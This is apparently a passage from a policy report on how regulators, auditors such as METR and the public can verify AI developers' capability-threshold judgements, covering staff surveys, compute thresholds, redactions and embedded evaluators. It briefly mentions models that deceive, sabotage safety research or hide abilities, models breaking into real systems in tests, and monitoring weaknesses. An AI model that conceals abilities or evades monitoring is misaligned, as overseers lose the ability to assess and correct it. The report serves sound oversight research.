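By then the survey was no longer Anthropic's main evidence. The company had changed its threshold to replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview fell short mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, and acknowledged that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

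To help readers, Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising a program, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. These examples show outsiders what the staff had in mind. But Anthropic chose them partly because they were easy to share, and a few failures can't show how often the model succeeds.

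Mythos Preview was further ahead of earlier models than the trend predicted, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not helped significantly. It called these interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail.

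Anthropic used the same method for its decisions on Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It gave most weight to its staff's experience, together with its capability index and internal measures that it published only in part, for competitive reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also reports results from an internal test called CoBench. In this test, a model is given Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

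Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model on Anthropic's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. These scores are far enough below 85% to be reassuring if 85% is the right threshold, but that threshold is a judgement. Anthropic also relied on judgement when test scores conflicted with its staff's views. Staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5, but it scored slightly lower, and Anthropic suggested that the test might be at fault.

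Better questions could make staff opinions more informative. A reader commenting on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pointed out that questions about how much faster people work, or what share of the work AI does, don't account for AI changing which work a company takes on. For example, someone may use AI to finish a task ten times faster, but it may be a task nobody would have bothered with before.

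### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, but says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. But in a post on the day of release, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits" the level.

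The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which California's SB 53 had made legally binding a month earlier. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

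OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model lacked such autonomy, citing indirect tests "confirmed by internal expert judgments", including those of its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

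Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

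The critics have the stronger argument about procedure. Outsiders can read the framework, but a company that explains an ambiguous rule only when it releases the model has chosen its interpretation after learning how much each option would burden it. A law could discourage this by requiring ambiguous wording to be interpreted against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

The disagreement about autonomy is harder to resolve. Leading a benchmark does not show that a model can work independently for long periods in practice, so the Midas Project's evidence was suggestive at most. OpenAI had more evidence, but outsiders could not question the experts whose judgement it cited.

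OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence about hacking and no definitive test of autonomy, but it assumed that the model had crossed the hacking threshold and concluded that it had not crossed the autonomy threshold. The indirect tests may justify the difference, but the company decided how much evidence each conclusion needed. A rule could remove that choice by stating what follows when the evidence is inconclusive.

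The dispute had no clear outcome. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing at least five weeks later, mentioned no ruling and noted that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

### What outsiders can check about a judgement

An auditor with the records could check much of how a company formed its opinion. For a survey, the records include the list of participants, how the company chose them, the exact questions and the original answers. Heavy users, whom Anthropic chose in November 2025, know the model well but may be unusually enthusiastic about it, while a wider range of staff, as in February, includes people who may not know how to get the best from it.

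The auditor could also look for conflicts of interest, since employees may expect to gain from a release or fear the consequences of blocking one. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. An auditor can confirm that the pressure existed without being able to measure its effect.

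Readers can easily miss dissent when a company publishes only the final answers to a survey. Five of the people counted in "none of the participants" had first answered differently. A company could publish the initial and final answers without naming anyone, and explain why it followed up on each answer. It could also follow up on a random sample of the reassuring answers, so that corrections could go in either direction.

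Outsiders can check whether the right people made the decision and followed the steps in the right order. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk. An auditor could ask when the group met, what it read, whether any member disagreed and whether leadership overruled it. Anthropic's policy provides for anonymous reports of non-compliance and for outside review of whether the company followed its procedures.

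An auditor can't establish in the same way that an opinion was sincere. Private interviews would help, as would comparing people's answers with what they had already written to colleagues. Their actions are also evidence. If managers believed that a model could do everything an entry-level researcher does, they would probably hire fewer people at that level. But even a sincere opinion can be wrong, so an auditor who checks every step of the procedure may still not know whether the conclusion is right.

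### Asking a second panel

An independent panel can check the first judgement and add an opinion of its own. METR did both in its review of the February report. It corrected a factual claim by establishing that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered the question. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, which was another opinion, but a valuable one because it drew on separate evidence.

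Suppose a company's panel would miss a crossed threshold 20% of the time, and so would an outside panel. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But suppose that in 10% of cases the company's evidence is so misleading that everyone who relies on it misses the crossing. If each panel still misses 20% overall, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Adding more panels that read the same evidence cannot bring that figure below 10%.

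A second panel therefore needs its own evidence as well as independent members. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September only partly met this condition. It drew mainly on METR's knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran three tests over ten working days. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

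METR also suspected that the staff's 4× productivity estimate for Mythos Preview was too high, whereas it had worried that the Opus 4.6 survey understated that model's abilities. Staff opinions can be wrong in either direction, so a regulator can't correct for them by assuming that employees always play down the risk.

The terms of a review affect how much readers can learn from it. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report, so the public could see only a review that Anthropic allowed. It didn't use the veto and removed nothing from the review. It had let METR tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR published the review on 8 May, which was useful for the next Risk Report but too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August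 report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

If the two panels disagree, an outsider learns that the question is open but not which panel is right, so the rule must specify what happens next. It could treat the threshold as crossed if either panel thought so, which would catch more real crossings but also produce more false alarms. If each panel independently had a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a crossing, a developer below the threshold would have a 19% chance of facing the extra duties.

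### Judging the judges by their record

Outsiders who can't evaluate a particular opinion might instead look at how often the same experts have been right before. This works for weather forecasters, who make thousands of forecasts and soon learn what happened. AI companies make only a few threshold decisions a year, so outsiders have a much shorter record to check.

Suppose experts make ten independent judgements and are 95% sure of each. Even if their confidence is justified, the chance of at least one error is

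1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

One error in ten decisions therefore proves little. Exactly one error is slightly more likely from experts who are right 95% of the time (32%) than from experts who are right 80% of the time (27%), because the weaker experts would usually make more. Three or more errors would be much stronger evidence, since the probability is about 1% for the better experts and 32% for the weaker ones. But the weaker experts would make two or fewer errors about two-thirds of the time, so a good record over ten decisions wouldn't show that the experts' confidence was justified.

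A changed opinion doesn't always mean the earlier one was wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but it had become less certain. In November, it announced that it had met its AI research threshold. It didn't base the announcement on observations of its current models, so the announcement doesn't show that it was wrong about Mythos 5.1 in September.

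Another revision did expose a mistake. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", partly because filters screened dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found the filters had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, says Anthropic retrospectively revised the February rating. This error could be discovered without a weapon appearing, because the rating depended partly on which chats the filters covered, and an auditor could have checked that in the logs.

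Many other judgements can never be checked against later events. If no catastrophe follows a release, the risk may have been one in a million or one in ten. If a company adds safeguards because it thinks a model is dangerous, nobody finds out what would have happened without them. Even the February survey's three-month forecast was hard to score, because Anthropic had a much stronger model by April and its staff had little reason to keep building tools to turn Opus 4.6 into a researcher.

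Companies could make their judgements easier to score by adding predictions that can later be checked. For example, staff who judge that a model can't replace researchers could also give the probability that it will complete a particular set of new projects without help by a given date. An outsider could collect these predictions over several years and check whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. Good results would be a reason to trust the same people on similar questions, but a much weaker reason to trust them about a weapon that nobody has tried to build.

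## What access regulators, auditors and the public have

Outsiders need to see a company's records to judge its experts or its measurements, and some outsiders see far more than others. The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model's training compute figure. METR staff examined Anthropic's data on training compute between August and October 2026, with Anthropic's permission. California's SB 53 gives officials no routine way to see the figure, and the public has to rely on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of 30.

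### What officials can demand

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Office's main powers, which are to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93.

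For a compute threshold, the power to demand documents matters most. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the compute they used, even for models below the European threshold, with an exception for some models released under open licences. The Office can therefore question a company that denies having crossed the threshold. A company that supplies false or incomplete information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

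If the documents don't show whether a developer has complied, the Office can test the model itself. It can request access through the model's interface or request the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It could then rerun a benchmark with a harness and budget it chooses. To check an uplift trial, it would probably do better to demand the developer's records.

Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which lets them decide much of what counts as relevant or adequate evidence. The Office could confirm every number in a company's file and still be relying on the company's own idea of a conclusive test. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices, so that they would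 have to explain each choice. This would help most with thresholds that depend on judgement.

American state officials see much less. Under SB 53, the largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report serious incidents there, normally within 15 days. Otherwise, officials mostly read the same frameworks and model reports as the public. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can sue over violations, and the law protects employees working on safety who report a serious danger.

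SB 53 doesn't give any official a standing right to inspect training logs or test a model. At the compute threshold, the law relies almost entirely on trusting developers to count their own compute correctly. A developer that counts its model as below 10^26 operations doesn't have to publish a report on it, so the state would probably need a leak or an outside estimate before it had a reason to investigate. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", though they think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

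New York's law is similar but adds the disclosure statement that companies file with the state. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires audits. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Illinois law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. If a company's framework leaves a threshold to a committee's judgement, an auditor in Illinois can confirm that the committee followed its procedure but can't check its answer against the law, which doesn't define the threshold separately.

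Other new state laws concern who may audit. They may produce better auditors, but they don't require developers to hire one. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state's new registry from offering an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

### What four levels of audit could confirm

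Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The table applies them to trigger inputs. The costs and dates are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could confirm | What an auditor could miss | Cost and earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks; several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The model shows a dangerous ability in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible already |
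| 2 | Months; internal documents, compute allocation records, staff interviews | The company ran sampled tests as described, on the model it actually uses, and followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years of continuous oversight; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the threshold | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
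| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records from the hardware | The same, even if the company is actively trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; chips compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor takes the company's compute figure largely on trust. A level 2 auditor can catch a developer that reported only its favourable test results, and can read the records behind an expert judgement or an uplift trial, but wouldn't discover a training run that the company had never mentioned. The auditor might therefore confirm that one model used 9 × 10^25 operations, but couldn't rule out that the company has another model above 10^26. Ruling out such a model takes level 3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult at best when they wrote. They considered level 4 infeasible, though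 it might serve to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence about a single model, because developers keep many versions, including research models that only their own staff use. An audit could correctly place the public model below a threshold while a stronger internal model was above it. Internal models matter most for Anthropic's AI research threshold, because a model can speed up the company's research without going on sale.

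Cost is a weak objection to the lower levels. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier state duties begin. Companies have stronger reasons to resist handing over secrets, but Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A trigger could include a similar rule that the regulator treats the threshold as crossed if a developer won't show the records.

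A *compliance review* is narrower, because the reviewer only checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that such reviews can improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but that they also add costs and security risks and may damage the company's reputation. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who conducts the review, what the reviewer may read and how much the reviewer discloses. A review before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could have identified the ambiguous wording that OpenAI and its critics later argued about, but it could not have shown how independently the model could work.

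Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor hired in December may at first have no such standards to audit against. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't determine what the auditor may see or publish.

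### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic made a more specific commitment in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training processes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

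The evaluators have the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are an improvement on those for METR's review of the February Risk Report, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Using evaluators with different skills makes sense, because someone who can audit compute records may be unable to judge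 a weapons trial.

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what this kind of access can achieve. It began in August, a month before Amodei's commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

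METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

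Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. METR had far better access than the public, but it still could not say with confidence whether the pace had doubled. Outsiders can use access to check whether the company's numbers are genuine, but not to settle how to convert them into a rate of progress. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

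Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Companies don't always redact this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. That report concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies would misbehave, and evidence about that is less valuable to competitors than evidence about how quickly a company can improve its models.

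### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

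Embedding the evaluators could strengthen those ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, expects auditors to find it hard to criticise people they have drinks with on Fridays. But he thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. It would be difficult to give them that access without risking capture. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people who move between auditing and industry.

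METR's published record is the best evidence against the charge of capture. It has published a critical review of Anthropic's February report, as well as weaknesses its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. This shows that METR is willing to criticise companies that give it access, but outsiders can't tell from it whether METR has ever softened a criticism.

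Money seems to be a smaller problem in METR's case. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. By August it had also raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work or continued access, and METR can't do this work without Anthropic's permission.

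Developers can withdraw that permission. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute had evaluated its earlier models. Amodei's essay on embedded evaluators appeared a few days later. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but even a government body depends on the developer's goodwill if it has no legal right to test a model.

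*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena. Either proposal could answer Gyges' objection about revocable access if the company could not choose or dismiss the evaluators on its own. The comparison with bank supervisors would then be much closer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report.

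The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix through legislation. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, so two and a half full-time staff would be too few at a company like Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum finds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that their results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, emphasises expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

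Outside evaluators often have little time as well. Some told Axios that they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share one interface with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Under those conditions, a finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold is especially weak evidence.

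Companies have reason to worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or let someone steal them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored company devices and secure rooms for the most sensitive material. They also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute used sealed hardware to protect both the model and the tests, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

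### What the public can see

The public mostly depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei acknowledges that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anyone can also test a released model through its public interface, subject to its filters, but outsiders can't test a model that only the company's staff use.

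Published documents still let readers check whether a company's statements are consistent. The Midas Project noticed without special access that a new xAI model had scored above the company's own limit on dishonest answers. Readers can also examine choices that affect a score, if the company discloses them. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which counts refusals as successes in a test of what the model can do, assuming that a model that declines a task could have completed it.

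How refusals are counted can decide whether a threshold applies. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 45 and refuses 25. It scores 55% if refusals count as successes, as in OpenAI's method, and 30% if they count as failures, so a 50% trigger would apply only under OpenAI's method. That method is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Readers can recalculate the score the other way only if they know the number of refusals as well as the total.

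### When an auditor can't publish the number

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much a redaction can hide even when the public text is accurate. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

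METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is indeed less than two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The threshold refers to doubling, so readers most needed to know how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

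The public learned this only because METR had read the private version and could publish its disagreement. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". In the August case, redactions did not stop METR from questioning Anthropic's account, which suggests that Chiodo's view is too pessimistic. But METR did not publish its review until November, about three months after the report. Edwards' objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question" is harder to answer. Evidence that AI is speeding up research can be both useful to competitors and unwelcome to the company, and outsiders can't tell which of these led the company to redact it.

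Sometimes the public gets a conclusion without any number. For example, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Readers learn something about the company's compute from this, but not enough to work out which Claude models exceeded 10^26 operations.

The value of an auditor's conclusion depends on what the auditor would have reported if the facts had been different. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If an honest auditor detects 90% of crossings and never raises a false alarm, a verdict of "not crossed" lowers the readers' estimate to about 4%.

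Now suppose the auditor is afraid of losing access and would report half of the crossings it detects as "not crossed". It would then give that verdict for 55% of crossed thresholds, the 10% it missed and the 45% it concealed. The same verdict would lower the readers' estimate only to

(0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7) ≈ 19%.

Publishing the number would give other people a chance to notice that something was wrong, although an auditor under pressure could still publish a misleading number.

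An auditor can often reveal more than a verdict without revealing the exact figure. It could report that a model used between half and all of the compute allowed, and state the margin of error and which records it examined. It could also publish a hash of the exact figure combined with a long random string. If the company later let the auditor release the figure and the string, anyone could confirm that the auditor had not changed the figure since publishing the hash. The random string prevents people from finding the figure by hashing likely values until one matches.

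In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors are ready to verify claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because the science is young, methods aren't settled, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, since the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

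The case for giving readers the underlying data is much weaker for training compute than for the pace of research. Two competent auditors with the same logs and counting rules should arrive at similar compute totals, so readers lose fairly little if they see only the conclusion of an auditor they trust. METR's estimates of the pace of research ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and readers would need the underlying data to see which choices produced the difference. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld concerned the pace of research.

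## Should checkability count when a trigger is chosen?

Outsiders can confirm a compute total much more easily than they can confirm that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, but the pace of research has more to do with the danger. Anyone who writes a trigger will often have to choose between an input that outsiders can check and one that follows the danger more closely. The argument for giving weight to checkability has four steps:

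1. A trigger binds a developer only if someone else can establish that the developer has crossed the threshold.
2. A developer usually gains by reporting that it has not.
3. If nobody checks the input, reports will drift in the developer's favour.
4. A less relevant input that outsiders can check may therefore protect people better than a more relevant one that they can't.

The last step is a claim about amounts. It holds only if misreporting would let through more dangerous models than the cruder input misses.

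### Binding a developer without checking it

Economists study a similar problem in the allocation of scarce goods. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, consider a housing authority that gives priority to applicants who, for example, are disabled or have no disqualifying record as tenants. Applicants can't forge documents, but they choose which ones to submit. Huang and Lee call a claim certifiable only if everyone entitled to make it has evidence that nobody else could produce. A disability document may prove a disability, but it doesn't prove that the applicant has no disqualifying record. Telling applicants to submit everything doesn't help, because the authority can't tell whether they have.

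A developer that claims to be below a threshold is like an applicant who claims to have no bad record. It can show genuine results from a test that its model failed, but a developer whose model passed another test could show the same kind of results and leave out the pass. Huang and Lee propose withdrawing a priority when the evidence can't support it. The equivalent for an AI trigger is to treat the threshold as crossed until the developer proves otherwise, much as Anthropic did under its policy for Claude Opus 4.

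One objection to counting checkability is that people keep many promises nobody checks, because they fear a damaged reputation, a lawsuit, or a colleague who might talk. Dean and Larsen rely on this when they recommend that companies publish their compute disclosures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. It would not stop executives who are willing to lie, staff who mislead their leaders, or companies that game the definition without saying anything false. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that with harsh enough penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though auditors would be better.

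These pressures work only if somebody can eventually establish the facts, so they add more force to a rule about a number than to a rule about an opinion. If a company certifies that it used 9 × 10^25 operations and its logs add up to 2 × 10^26, it has made a false statement. If it certifies that its model gives novices no "significant" help, a court would have much more trouble deciding whether that was false. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue over facts the company left out, but they have to identify those facts.

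The penalty also has to be large compared with the cost of the duty. A developer might lose $50 million by delaying a release, and have a 10% chance of being found out if it hides that it has crossed the threshold. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation gives an expected penalty of $100,000, far less than the delay would cost. A European fine of 3% on a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, which gives an expected penalty of $60 million, more than the cost of the delay. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected penalty would fall to $30 million, and hiding the crossing would again cost less than the delay.

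### Developers that report against their own interest

Some developers don't try to stay below every threshold. OpenAI has applied its weapons safeguards without definitive evidence that a model needed them, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met its AI research threshold.

Since June, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect the company more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this had a competitive downside.

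But a company can want a duty for other reasons. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. That objection is weaker if the threshold applies only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives, but they don't need to if they can check the input.

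The argument holds as long as some developers sometimes gain by under-reporting. If four developers report honestly and a fifth doesn't, the fifth can skip the duty and release its model sooner. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) point out in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* that a rule based on a score people can falsify may unfairly penalise those who find falsifying harder. Their examples of falsification include parents who give false addresses to get their children into good schools and firms that understate their workforce to avoid legal obligations.

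Honest developers have a lot to gain from checks. Dean and Larsen argue that verified disclosures would let competitors and the public trust a company that says it is slowing down, which might encourage its rivals to slow down too.

### Drift in unchecked and checked inputs

Developers seldom need to lie to lower an unchecked input. They can choose a weaker harness, a smaller computing budget or a convenient reading of an ambiguous rule, and each choice may be defensible. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a rule that would be best if everyone reported truthfully leads people to falsify. Even a rule designed with falsification in mind usually leaves some falsification, which places a heavy burden on those who do it. They therefore work out the best rules under which nobody has a reason to falsify.

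Suppose crossing 50% on a test costs a developer $50 million in safeguards and delay, while lowering the measured score costs $2 million a point in staff time and risk of discovery. A developer whose model would score 55% could spend $12 million to bring it down to 49% and avoid the $50 million. If the same $50 million in duties were instead phased in evenly between 35% and 65%, each point would add about $1.7 million. That is less than the $2 million needed to lower the score by a point, so the developer would have no financial reason to do it.

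Lowering a benchmark score is often very cheap. If it cost only $100,000 a point, the duties would have to grow so slowly with the score that they would hardly depend on it. Checks help even when they don't catch everyone, because they raise the cost of hiding.

Developers can also get around a trigger even when outsiders can check the quantity it uses. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, warned that compute thresholds could encourage developers to game them instead of dealing with the risks. Developers could improve a model without using much more compute by using better data, training it further on a stronger model's answers, or giving it tools.

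In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a good case that a developer who avoids a compute threshold by using less compute also reduces the danger, because with a given training method, less compute generally produces a less capable model. A benchmark doesn't offer this protection, because a developer can design a model to score badly while keeping the ability the test was meant to measure.

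But training methods change. McCandlish thinks a compute threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models below 10^26 to avoid the law, since training efficiently saves money anyway. Still, the threshold became much less relevant to Anthropic's models. An audit wouldn't have revealed this, because the compute figures could all have been correct.

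### When a cruder input misses fewer dangerous models

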